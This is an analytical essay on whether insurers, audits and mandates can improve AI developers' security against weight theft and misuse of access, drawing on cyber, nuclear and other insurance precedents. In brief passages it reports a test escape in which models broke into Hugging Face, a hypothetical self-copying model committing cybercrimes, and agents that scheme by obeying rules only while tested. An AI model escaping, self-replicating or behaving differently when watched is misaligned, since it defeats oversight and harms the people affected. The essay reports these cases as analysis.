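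Insurers can offer advice as well as set a price. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) notes that cyber policies increasingly include prevention requirements and services, and that these matter most to small firms and others with little expertise. A leading AI developer employs security specialists who know its systems far better than an insurer could. But the insurer may know things they don't, such as that thieves got into two of the insurer's other clients through a maintenance contractor that the developer also uses. The advice may also address the wrong stage of an attack, since most cyber policies encourage companies to manage the consequences of a breach rather than prevent it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025).

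Customers can make insurance worth far more than the discount. Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses. If a developer earns $60 million a year in profit from customers who insist on insurance, and no insurer will cover it without the $40 million control, the control pays for itself even if the premium doesn't fall. This works only if every insurer requires the control, because otherwise the developer will go to one that doesn't. Customers also have to care about what the insurer checked, not just whether the developer is insured. A bank that buys an AI service wants to know that the policy would pay if the service lost the bank's records, but it has less reason to ask whether the insurer checked who can copy the model weights.

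In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout argues that a premium can reduce harm even if it doesn't depend on a company's security. He points out that the premium still rises with the company's size and how much it uses AI, which discourages the company from doing too much of a risky activity. The argument is sound in principle, and the effect might matter to a small firm that spends a large share of its revenue on premiums. But a leading developer that pays a few million dollars a year for cover is unlikely to run fewer agents because of it.

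### Security that depends on other companies

A company's security often depends on what other companies do, and in such cases insurance can lead companies to take more care than they would without it. Suppose two AI developers use the same contractor to maintain their servers, so a thief who gets into one developer's network can reach the other's through the contractor's accounts. Each developer could restrict the contractor's access for $12 million a year, which would reduce its own expected losses by $8 million a year and the other developer's by the same amount. Neither will do this alone, because it would spend $12 million to save $8 million, but if both did, each would save $16 million for the same $12 million.

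An insurer that covers both developers could offer each a policy that requires the restriction, and promise that the other has accepted the same requirement. Each developer would be $4 million a year better off, and the insurer could keep part of the gain. Khalili and colleagues call this selling commitment in their 2018 paper. They found that it creates a market for insurance even when both clients are indifferent to risk. For risk-averse clients, they identified a condition under which security is better than without insurance.

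The result depends on a single insurer that can screen its clients accurately. In practice, a dozen insurers may share each developer's policy, and none of them can promise what the other developer will do. The gains also go only to the clients. If the thief used a stolen model against hospitals, the insurer and its clients would not take the hospitals' losses into account unless the same insurer covered those losses.

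In *Embracing and Controlling Risk Dependency in Cyber-insurance Policy Underwriting*, Khalili, Liu and Romanosky consider an insurer that covers both a service provider and the customers who suffer when it has a breach. The insurer can profit by giving the provider a discount for better security, because it then pays fewer claims from the customers. In the $40 million example, suppose the developer's insurer would also have to pay $2.5 billion of the outsiders' losses under other policies. The control would save the insurer $25 million a year on those policies and $5 million on the developer's own. If the insurer passed all of these savings on, the control would be worth $45 million to the developer, which would then buy it.

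However, the developer's premium is only $10 million, so the insurer could not pass on $30 million as a discount and would have to help pay for the control instead. It would also keep the saving only until its other customers renewed their policies, when competitors could offer them lower prices that reflected the reduced risk. The insurer might prefer to add an exclusion to the other policies.

Economists' models generally give little reason to expect that insurance alone will improve security. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022), a survey, reports that in most papers insurance gives companies no added incentive to protect themselves, and that companies may buy it in place of protection. The survey treats this as a possible argument for fines, rebates or minimum levels of investment. In the models where insurance does help, the insurer can mostly observe its clients' security and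 set prices accordingly, and some of these models also assume that it cares about the welfare of everyone involved. These results are not evidence of how real companies behave.

### The race between developers

Trout considers competition a more serious distortion in AI than judgment-proofness. Developers believe that whoever leads will win an enormous market, so they put their money into staying ahead. They still have a commercial reason to fix a chatbot that invents facts, because it loses them customers, but much less reason to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly hurt outsiders. One of Trout's examples of such a disaster was a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. About seven months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, though the results were far less serious.

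Competition both encourages and discourages better security. A developer in a race has a strong reason to keep its model weights and methods from its rivals, even without pressure from an insurer. It has less reason to accept controls that slow its own staff and agents. If a new approval rule delayed a model by a week and cost Anthropic 2% of that week's revenue, the company would lose about $26 million, more than the control in the $40 million example was worth to it. OpenAI accepted extra cost and delay when it tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident, but a lower premium is unlikely to have been the reason.

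Trout acknowledges that exactly priced premiums would not change this trade-off. He expects insurers to help in other ways, such as enforcing safety codes and paying for research that no single developer would fund because its rivals would benefit too. An insurer that covers several developers doesn't care which of them wins. If it made the approval rule a condition of cover for all of them, each would lose a week and none would fall behind. Trout thinks this could set a minimum standard but could not guarantee the best level of care.

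A developer can avoid a condition that insurers share by finding an insurer that doesn't impose it, or by paying for its own losses, which the largest developers can afford to do. The condition therefore works only if developers need the insurance, and those with the most money and the most capable models need it least. This is why Trout wants the government to require developers to insure against catastrophes.

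The second step of his framework is to determine whether insurers would make the effort. The table compares his four factors with the position of the leading developers in 2026.

| Factor | When Trout expects more effort from insurers | The leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | Customers are few and large, so inspecting each one is worth the cost | They fit this well |
| Risk | The policy covers large, rare losses, and the law makes clear who must pay | Policies leave out much of the possible harm, and liability is uncertain |
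| Insurer | It specialises in one industry, or its policyholders own it | They buy mostly from general insurers |
| Insurance market | Few insurers compete, so each keeps the benefit of its work on prevention | Many insurers share each large policy and compete for business |

The first row is encouraging because people in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million than to smaller ones. The last row is less encouraging, since an insurer that shares the policy with many others gains little from finding a weakness and may lose the customer to a competitor the following year.

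Theft of model weights is a particularly difficult risk for this approach. Trout finds that insurers struggle when the harm comes from criminals, who adapt to new defences and may move on to a less protected company. Insurers also struggle when years pass between a mistake and the claim, because a higher premium then comes too late to discourage the mistake. Intruders who copy a model may go undetected for that long.

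Another problem with liability insurance is that the insurer pays what its client legally owes, not for the harm itself. If victims have to prove that an AI company was negligent, the insurer can save money either by helping to fix a security weakness or by making sure nobody writes a report about it. Trout calls the second kind of saving the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. A lawyer who advises the company not to put an investigator's findings in writing costs much less than a $40 million security control, and may reduce the insurer's expected payments by just as much.

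## What cyber insurance and older insured industries show

Insurers have sold cyber cover for almost thirty years, long enough to check whether they have made their clients safer or mainly limited their clients' legal liability. Insurers of boilers, electrical equipment, doctors and nuclear plants have faced the same choice for longer, and some of them probably reduced accidents.

### What officials hoped for in 2012

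In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought together 60 people, including insurers, corporate risk managers, security experts and academics, for a day to discuss why the cyber insurance market was still so small. The department's report on the meeting, *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012), cites the Department of Commerce's view that such insurance was potentially an "effective, market-driven way of increasing cybersecurity". Insurers would base premiums on how well each client protected itself, and clients would adopt better practices to pay less.

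Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that officials and companies preferred insurers to regulators for improving cybersecurity because insurers could learn from their claims which controls worked. Insurers also updated their policies every year, while the government could take many years to pass a single regulation.

Tyler Moore, a computer scientist who spoke at the meeting, thought premiums might become a measure of security. If a control cost $50,000 and cut the premium by $60,000 (invented figures), a company would know it was worth buying. But he pointed out that hackers often break into one company's computers to attack another's, so the first company does not bear all the losses. He thought it extremely unlikely that insurers would ever cover a cyber catastrophe.

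Officials often had fire insurance in mind as a model, but the fire safety engineer Jason Averill explained that cyberattacks are harder to predict than fires. Fires have similar causes each year, so engineers can predict losses and work out which precautions are worth their cost. Arson accounts for only about 7% of American fires, and most arsonists are unsophisticated juveniles, whereas hackers are usually skilled and change their methods when targets improve their defences.

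Many participants listed industrial espionage and the loss of trade secrets among the risks that insurers could not cover, so the closest equivalent to the theft of model weights was outside the plan from the start. The department held four such meetings up to 2014, according to *Cybersecurity Insurance*, a web page by CISA, the department's cyber security agency. In about 2020, when the page was published, CISA was still discussing how a database of incidents might lead to policies that "reward" good practice.

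### What had happened by 2020

Woods and Moore later checked these hopes against the evidence in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* They examined five ways insurers might improve security: assessing clients, offering discounts, writing obligations into contracts, helping after an attack, and producing knowledge about what works. They drew on Woods's interviews with underwriters at Lloyd's and on other researchers' studies of forms, filings and claims.

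Insurers assessed their clients, but not in depth. One underwriter said that a company could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on. Insurers also offered discounts for security controls, but most controls cost far more than they saved in premiums. The discounts tended to be for controls that clients already had, and Woods and Moore suggest that such discounts do little to persuade clients to adopt new ones.

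Contractual obligations were the weakest of the five. In the mid-2000s, Majuca and colleagues found policies that excluded losses caused by a failure to back up files, and expected this to make clients keep backups. Woods and Moore found that such terms were largely missing from later policies. The exception was a case in which the insurer Columbia Casualty refused to pay Cottage Health System, which had used factory-default settings and software too old to receive security updates. Many people in the industry thought Cottage should have negotiated those terms out of its contract. Brokers earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more by negotiating for broad cover than for a cheaper policy with strict conditions.

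Cyber insurance succeeded mainly in providing help after an attack, which all the underwriters agreed reduced losses. Axon and colleagues' study of 70 claims, cited by Woods and Moore, found that lawyers were the most common expense. Insurers can see when a fast response makes a claim smaller, but they can't measure attacks that never happen. A theoretical paper by Hui, Hui and Yue (2019), in *Cyber Insurance and Risk Management*, predicts the same pattern, with insured companies doing less to prevent attacks and more to limit the damage afterwards. At an AI company, a response team could shorten an outage or reduce the cost of leaked customer records, but it could not recover model weights that a thief had already copied.

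Insurers did not produce much knowledge either. One closed its research subsidiary in the early 2000s, and policies changed little between 2007 and 2017. In a 2017 survey of 395 insurance professionals, only 15% said that events such as the WannaCry ransomware attack had moderately or significantly affected underwriting.

Woods and Moore contrast this record with the security standard for payment cards. The card companies agreed on one detailed standard, and they can stop a shop from taking cards, a much more serious threat than a higher premium. Insurers that tried to enforce a common standard this way would probably break competition law. But even the card standard has not worked well. After nearly every large theft of card data, investigators concluded that the victim had not complied, and Woods and Moore think this has made other companies less willing to spend money on complying.

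### The ransomware years

Insurers changed their approach after ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers had not expected the rise and doubled or tripled premiums for many policyholders. Underwriters had told Woods and Moore that they wanted cover to become scarcer so they could ask tougher questions. Cover did become scarcer after the rise in claims, and a broker could no longer easily take a client with poor security to a less demanding insurer.

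Many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication and sound backups before selling a policy. Trout says insurers reached a consensus on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, software that monitors each computer for signs of an intruder. Insurers also started to scan clients' systems throughout the year instead of relying on an annual questionnaire.

Requirements worked better than discounts because a company could turn down a discount. Multi-factor authentication is fairly cheap and blocks a common way into a company's network. Backups let a victim recover without paying a ransom, which the insurer would often have covered. Ransomware claims came in every month, so an insurer that required the right measures could expect to save money within the year.

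Insurers probably sped up the spread of multi-factor authentication, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their worries with making it standard. But in 2021 Google also began to switch on a second login step for millions of its users, and President Biden ordered federal agencies to adopt multi-factor authentication. Some companies would therefore have adopted it without pressure from an insurer.

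The pressure from scarce cover did not last. American cyber premiums fell by 7% in early 2025 even though claims rose, according to figures from the broker Aon in Insurance Business' *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model*. Pain and Romanosky (2026), writing for the Geneva Association, a think tank funded by insurers, acknowledge that insurers still struggle to tell clients with high cyber risk from those with low risk. They add that clients often ignore the security services in their policies. In one survey, nearly a third of respondents didn't know whether their policy included free security services.

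### Whether insured companies suffered fewer attacks

Surveys suggest that insurance leads companies to spend more on security. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, which Pain and Romanosky cite, 76% of companies said they had increased their security spending to apply for cyber insurance. Sophos sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. The survey also measured spending rather than attacks, and managers may credit the insurance application for purchases they had already planned.

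Insured companies also report noticing attacks sooner. Security Boulevard (2024) describes a survey by the research firm Forrester in which 25% of companies with a standalone cyber policy said they could detect a breach within seven days, compared with 19% of companies without cyber insurance. The difference is small, and insurance may not be its cause. A company with a large security department is more likely to detect intruders quickly, and probably also more likely to buy insurance and qualify for it.

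Insurers and brokers have better data, because they can link companies' answers about security to later claims. Stransky's *Quantifying the Cost of Cyber Risk* describes how the broker Marsh does this. For each security control, Marsh divides the probability of a claim among companies without it by the probability among companies with it. If 6% of companies without a control made a claim and 2% of companies with it did (invented figures), the ratio would be 3. The ratio would help an insurer choose clients, but it may exaggerate how much installing the control would reduce claims, because companies that have it probably also have better staff and other good controls. The data on controls also come from questionnaires, and the Travelers case showed that a "yes" on a form can be false.

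A fall in claims after 2021 could likewise occur without any company becoming safer. Say an insurer has 1,000 clients, of which 800 have good security and a 2% yearly chance of a claim, and 200 have poor security and a 10% chance. It can expect 36 claims a year, or 3.6 per hundred clients. If it stops covering the 200, the rate drops to 2 per hundred because the insurer no longer pays for the 20 attacks expected at those companies, even though the total number of attacks stays the same.

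Comparing the same companies before and after they buy insurance is a better method. Marsh and the University of St. Gallen did this to test whether insurance attracts ransomware gangs, who might expect an insured victim to pay. They used more than a decade of data on Marsh clients with revenue below $1 billion, matched buyers with non-buyers whose risk had followed a similar trend, and controlled for size, industry and location. Marsh's *MythBusters* reports no evidence that buying insurance made an attack more likely.

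Marsh does not report that insurance made an attack less likely either. If underwriting had greatly improved buyers' defences, this kind of study might have detected it. However, companies without cyber insurance have less reason to tell their broker about an attack, so Marsh may have missed more attacks on them, which could hide a real improvement among buyers. Marsh also sells insurance, and it has so far studied only how often attacks happen, not how much damage they do.

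Insurance may also replace security spending at some companies. *Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) compared listed companies' precautions using security scores from a specialist firm, and found that some strengthened their defences while others bought insurance and held more cash. Insurance's effect on ransom payments, which encourage further attacks, is also unclear. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, based partly on interviews with 65 professionals, found that they disagreed on whether insured victims were more likely to pay.

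Meanwhile, Pain and Romanosky put the median yearly loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, fifteen times what it was fifteen years earlier. This doesn't prove that insurance failed, since companies now depend far more on their computers and losses might have been higher without insurance. But after almost thirty years of cyber insurance, there is no good estimate of how many attacks it has prevented, if any.

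### Whether AI insurance will repeat this record

Schwarcz and Wolff, who both study cyber insurance, expect AI insurers to base premiums on revenue and industry, as cyber insurers have. They argue that judging one company's AI safety takes expertise that most insurers lack and costs money that a competitive insurer would rather not spend. Companies would then learn that better safety hardly changes their premiums.

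Each step in the argument has a precedent in cyber insurance. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data, and the data they had went out of date as attackers adapted. Insurers' questionnaires missed important details, but investigating more closely risked annoying clients and brokers. Insurers also didn't know which safeguards mattered most, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes preferred not to record which ones had been in place.

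Trout, who is on the other side of the debate, confirms this last problem. He reports that insurers' lawyers have sometimes stopped forensic investigators from sharing their findings even with the policyholder. If that happened after a theft of model weights, the AI company's engineers might never learn which account the thief used.

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that some AI risks will be easier to insure. Crashes of self-driving cars are visible and frequent enough for insurers to build good models, and many AI failures are accidents rather than attacks. But they think AI will change too quickly for past accidents to be much of a guide. They point to a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. This doesn't show how much access controls help, because there is no corresponding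 figure for companies that had no breach, but it does give insurers a clear reason to ask applicants about them.

Trout replies with data on insurers' loss ratios (the value of claims divided by premiums), which he says insurers usually aim to keep between 40% and 60%. In 2017 the WannaCry attack caused about $60 million of insured losses and NotPetya about $3 billion, yet the loss ratio for American cyber insurance that year was only 32.4%. Among the insurers that cover the largest and most complicated risks, only about 5% had loss ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017. Their ratios rarely went much above 130%, and they typically recovered within two years.

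NotPetya is weaker evidence than it looks because much of its cost fell on property insurers and so would not appear in the cyber loss ratio. Trout also notes that part of cyber insurers' profit comes from exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. An insurer that excludes the worst losses can price the remaining ones well without understanding the worst ones.

The ratio did rise steeply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent staff to work from home on poorly protected connections and gave criminals new ways to frighten and deceive them. He thinks the ratio's later return to normal supports this explanation. The pandemic probably made matters worse, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge in ransomware claims to 2019, before the pandemic began. Insurers had also raised premiums so much that the ratio would have fallen without any drop in attacks. According to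 Insurance Business, ransomware still caused many of the losses years after the lockdowns ended.

The loss ratio can't settle the disagreement in any case. If an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $60 million in claims, its ratio is 60%. If it then doubles every premium and its clients suffer the same attacks, the ratio falls to 30%. The insurer's finances are much better, but its clients are no safer. An insurer needs to predict its total claims to stay solvent, but to improve security through prices it also needs to know which clients cause those claims. Trout accepts that the ratio gives little information about that.

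Schwarcz and Wolff make the stronger case on prices, since even Trout doesn't claim that insurers can measure each client's risk accurately. Their conclusion that insurers have done little to strengthen security is less convincing, because the requirements insurers introduced during the ransomware years did not depend on accurate prices. Trout hopes that AI insurers will set such requirements from the start, though he agrees that this will not happen without government help.

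### Wiring, boilers and anaesthesia

Supporters of regulation by insurance have better examples outside cyber security. They choose ones that suit their case, as Trout admits both sides have done, but the mechanisms are still instructive.

American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. The laboratory tested products such as wires and switches against written standards, and insurers could require buildings to use only approved products. One test served every insurer, so no insurer had to pay alone for work that would also benefit its competitors. The results were easy to reproduce because the same insulation burns at roughly the same temperature whoever tests it.

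It is harder to say how many fires the laboratory prevented. Averill told the 2012 meeting that deaths, injuries and losses from fire in the United States had fallen since 1980. He credited many measures, including smoke alarms, sprinklers, building codes and less flammable mattresses. Insurers supported some of these, but legislators made many compulsory.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, sold inspections and insurance as one product. Its inspectors looked for corrosion, checked the safety valves and told owners what to repair, and the company could refuse to insure a dangerous boiler. It covered many boilers of similar design, so a fault found in one factory alerted it to possible faults in others. Explosions became rarer over the following decades, but how much the insurer contributed is uncertain here too, because steel also improved and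 governments began regulating boilers. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, the state wrote detailed rules, and American engineers later agreed a national code.

Anaesthetists learned from insurance claims without relying on premiums to encourage safer care. In the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists read insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. Many of the worst injuries had begun with a patient not getting enough oxygen, which better monitoring could often have revealed in time. Trout and colleagues write that the project turned these records into good practice that helped to reduce deaths sharply, and also made insurance easier to get. Monitoring equipment and training were improving in the same years, so the project was probably one cause among several. The project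 depended on detailed written accounts of what had gone wrong, and lawyers in cyber insurance have sometimes tried to prevent such accounts from being written.

The law can reduce the temptation to hide such accounts. In the 1910s American states made employers pay for workplace injuries whether or not the employer was at fault. Insurers could no longer save much by disputing blame, so they sent safety engineers into factories. Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines were also getting safer, and the period began more than a decade after the laws changed, so the figure is only rough evidence. An AI company's liability still depends largely on proof of fault.

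### Nuclear insurance

Nuclear power is closer to advanced AI because it has few operators and its worst accidents are extremely rare. A pool of insurers called American Nuclear Insurers covers American plants' liability to the public. Its engineers inspect and rate each site, and the rating can add a surcharge to the premium.

A plant's safety therefore affects its premium. Trout reports that the ratings correlate with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The institute usually keeps its index private, so the insurers' engineers seem to be measuring real differences in safety rather than copying a published score.

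It is less clear that the surcharges make plants safer. If a plant's base premium were $1 million a year, a 40% adjustment, about the largest that nuclear insurers have used, would change it by $400,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in sales each day it is shut. Lost sales therefore already give the operator a much stronger reason to avoid breakdowns than the surcharge does, and the regulator can close the plant. Trout writes that serious safety incidents have become more than ten times rarer "in no small part thanks to insurers", but the regulator and the industry's own institute were also working on safety over the same period.

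Insurers also seem to have judged the risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government report from the 1970s had estimated once in 20,000 years. A country with 100 reactors would expect one such accident every four years at the insurers' rate and one every 200 years at the government's. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Some of that accuracy may have been luck, because premiums include a margin for uncertainty. Unless the study removed all of that margin, the insurers actually expected accidents less often than once in 400 years.

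American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, pays only for the first part of a disaster. After inflation, its maximum cover is not much higher than in 1957. It still inspects carefully, which suggests that an insurer doesn't have to pay for a whole catastrophe to care about preventing it. But the limit has to be large compared with the insurer's income, and the insurer has to keep the savings from its inspections. Unlike an AI developer's insurers, the pool has no competitors and insures the same few plants year after year.

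### Directors' liability insurance

Insurance that pays claims against a company's directors and managers has a much poorer record of making managers behave better. The American law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and lawyers for their book *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010). They found that insurers considered how a company was run when they set the premium, but did very little to monitor the company after selling the policy. When shareholders sued, insurers usually helped pay for a settlement.

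This failure is relevant to AI companies because it happened even though insurers had a direct financial stake, since shareholders sue often and the settlements are large. One difficulty is that an inspector can't measure honesty the way an engineer measures boiler pressure. Another is that the managers an insurer would have to watch also choose the insurer, and the company pays the premium for them, so they have little reason to choose one that asks to attend board meetings. The managers of an AI company might be similarly reluctant to choose an insurer that wants live access to their logs.

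Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made a broader case against regulation by insurance in a 2022 article. Trout's list of failures from such critics' work includes underpricing and box-ticking, as well as insurers who did not control moral hazard, did not cooperate with each other, or encouraged clients to hide information. The critics accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but deny that insurers will generally reduce it just because they pay the claims. The record of directors' liability insurance supports them. An insurer can also profit from a dangerous activity if its premiums are high enough.

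### How theft and misuse of access compare

The table compares these cases with the main security risks at an AI facility, on five features that could explain why some insurers succeeded. The entries are rough judgements.

| Risk | Can an inspector measure the hazard? | Are losses frequent? | Does the insurer pay for much of the harm? | Few insurers, or close cooperation? | Does an adversary adapt? |
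|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared laboratory | Rarely |
| Boiler explosions | Yes | Yes, in the 19th century | Yes | A leading specialist | No |
| Injuries under anaesthesia | Yes | Yes, across a whole country | Yes | Shared claims files | No |
| Nuclear accidents | Mostly | No | Only the first part | One pool | Rarely |
| Claims against directors | Poorly | Yes | Yes | No | Managers may hide misconduct |
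| Ransomware | Partly | Yes | Often | No | Yes |
| Theft of model weights by outsiders | Partly | No, or nobody notices | Very little | No | Yes, including states |
| Misuse of access by employees | Partly | Unknown | Very little, if they take weights | No | Yes |
| Misuse of access by AI agents | Partly, through logs and tests | Small incidents probably are | Sometimes | No | Usually not, so far |

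No single feature of a risk determines whether insurance helps reduce it. Nuclear losses are rare, but the hazard is measurable and one insurance pool covers it. Ransomware gangs adapt, but their attacks are frequent and expensive enough for insurers to respond. Theft of model weights by outsiders has almost none of the features that helped in the other cases. Inspectors can test a two-person approval rule, but they have no way to measure the chance that a foreign intelligence agency will get around it.

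Terrorism insurance before September 2001 may be the nearest precedent for insuring against a catastrophic attack of this kind. American insurers commonly included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion. According to Trout, many insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply, and the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Insurers went from ignoring the risk to avoiding it, without first inspecting airports and rewarding the safer ones. Companies have since begun to model terrorism risk, but underwriters remain very unsure of the results.

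Insurers have more experience with dishonest employees. Participants at the 2012 meeting said that ordinary insurance for employee misconduct generally covered insider threats. This helps to explain why At-Bay asks on its form whether two people must approve large payments, but not whether two people must approve copying a model. Employees steal money fairly often, the amount is easy to establish, and the insurer reimburses it. If an engineer copies model weights, the insurer may have to pay almost nothing.

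Misuse of access by AI agents looks more like the risks in older industries where insurance succeeded. An agent that opens files it doesn't need is usually making a mistake rather than trying to get past security, and a tester can give it the same task a thousand times. Trout expects AI risks to be less adversarial than cyber risks, except where AI systems scheme against their creators. Scheming would make agents harder to test than boilers, because an agent that recognised a test might follow the rules only until the test was over.

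Thousands of businesses now use AI agents, so insurers should soon see enough small losses to learn which limits on access prevent them. Insurers could pool their records of these losses, as the anaesthetists did, although a new model might make some of the lessons out of date within months. But the agents with the most dangerous access run inside a few AI companies, which have no general duty to tell insurers about incidents that never lead to a claim.

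## Proposals to make insurance or audits compulsory

As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for leading AI developers require insurance. Only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. The state laws mostly require developers to publish a security plan and follow it.

### What the law requires

| Law | Security of model weights | Outside audit | Insurance |
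|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate protection for the most capable models and their hardware | No general duty | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A stated security goal that takes account of insiders, and measures to meet it | Outside evaluators for models, with exceptions | No |
| California's SB 53 | A published plan | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published plan that the company must follow | No | No |
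| Illinois's act, mostly from January 2028 | A published plan that the company must follow | Every year | No |

The EU imposes the most direct security duty. Article 55 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The act doesn't specify which attackers a company must be able to stop. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply. It lets them choose which attackers to defend against but requires them to consider insiders. The act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, far more than it could save on an insurance premium.

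The American laws rely on the company's own plan. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders, and how it uses third parties to assess risks. A company that hardly uses third parties can say so and still comply.

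New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires much the same framework as California's law. It lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a company that violates its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a company's framework promised the $40 million control from the earlier example, the fines for dropping the control could be less than the cost of keeping it. The law also gives cautious companies a reason to promise little, because a company that never promised the control would break no rule by lacking it.

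New York also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Unauthorised copying of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company might not have to report the theft of its weights. From 2028 the state will publish anonymised summaries of these incidents, but insurers could not learn from them how often such thefts happen.

Illinois went further in July 2026. As Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance and its internal controls. It must publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. (CSIS lists New York as requiring audits too, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the requirement did not survive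 into the final law.)

The version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Illinois Senate passed contains some protection against lenient audits. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes away. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year.

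*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the Illinois auditor also checks the company against its own framework. The auditor can test a specific rule, such as a requirement that two people approve every transfer of model weights. But if the framework says only that the company restricts access to suitable staff, the auditor may have to pass a company where one engineer can take all the weights. An insurer would need to read the framework to interpret the audit report.

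All three states apply these laws to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold may cover fewer dangerous models over time. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, performance that takes four times the threshold today will take half the threshold in two years. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models less advanced than the leading ones may also come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

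### A narrow, deep insurance mandate

Trout wants governments to make the leading AI developers insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He proposes that one specialised insurer cover all of these developers, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own jointly. He does not expect such an insurer to appear without a legal requirement. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could gain from compulsory insurance.

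He argues that a broad, shallow and permissive mandate would be the worse option. Suppose the law made every seller of an AI product carry $5 million of cover against any kind of claim. Most claims would come from faulty products, which customers already punish by going elsewhere, so insurance would add little incentive to improve them. It would still create moral hazard. Insurers would have thousands of small customers, few of them worth inspecting, and a $5 million limit would give them no stake in a disaster. If the law set few limits on who could provide the cover, a developer could choose the least demanding insurer or set up its own.

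Trout would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one firm they insure. If a developer put $2 billion into a captive, that money would be available to victims. But the developer's owners would bear the loss with or without the captive, and its inspectors would not be independent, because they would work for the managers they were inspecting. In a mutual with five equal members, by contrast, the other four would pay 80% of a claim against the fifth, so they would want to know how it protects its model weights.

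A mutual's members would also be competitors, so it would need its own engineers, bound not to share one member's secrets with another. Members might still suspect that a costly new requirement was meant to slow them down. They could also agree to keep standards lenient, since a strict standard would cost all of them money every year and a catastrophe might never come. Trout's single insurer would stop insurers competing on leniency, but it would also have no competition on quality, so a public regulator would have to oversee it.

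Trout also finds that insurance works best with a no-fault rule, or one that makes a single party liable. As with workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers could then save little by disputing blame. This would be a large change, because a developer would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

The most common objection to a mandate is that nobody can price the risk. Trout replies by citing insurers' record on cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, but that record is mixed. A better reply is that a mutual insurer can correct its price afterwards, by returning any surplus to its members or asking them to cover a shortfall, whereas a commercial insurer that misjudges the overall level of risk may go bankrupt. A mutual still has to judge which members are riskier than others, but an inspector can compare five facilities without knowing whether the yearly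 chance of a disaster is 0.1% or 2%.

The amount of cover available is a harder problem. OpenAI's cover was reportedly about $300 million, according to CSIS. Trout estimates that the most any company could buy is about $20 billion, nearly 70 times as much. If a law required $20 billion at once, developers might have to stop work until someone supplied it. Legislators could raise the requirement over several years while a mutual built up its funds, but the mutual would have little money to pay claims if a catastrophe happened in the second year.

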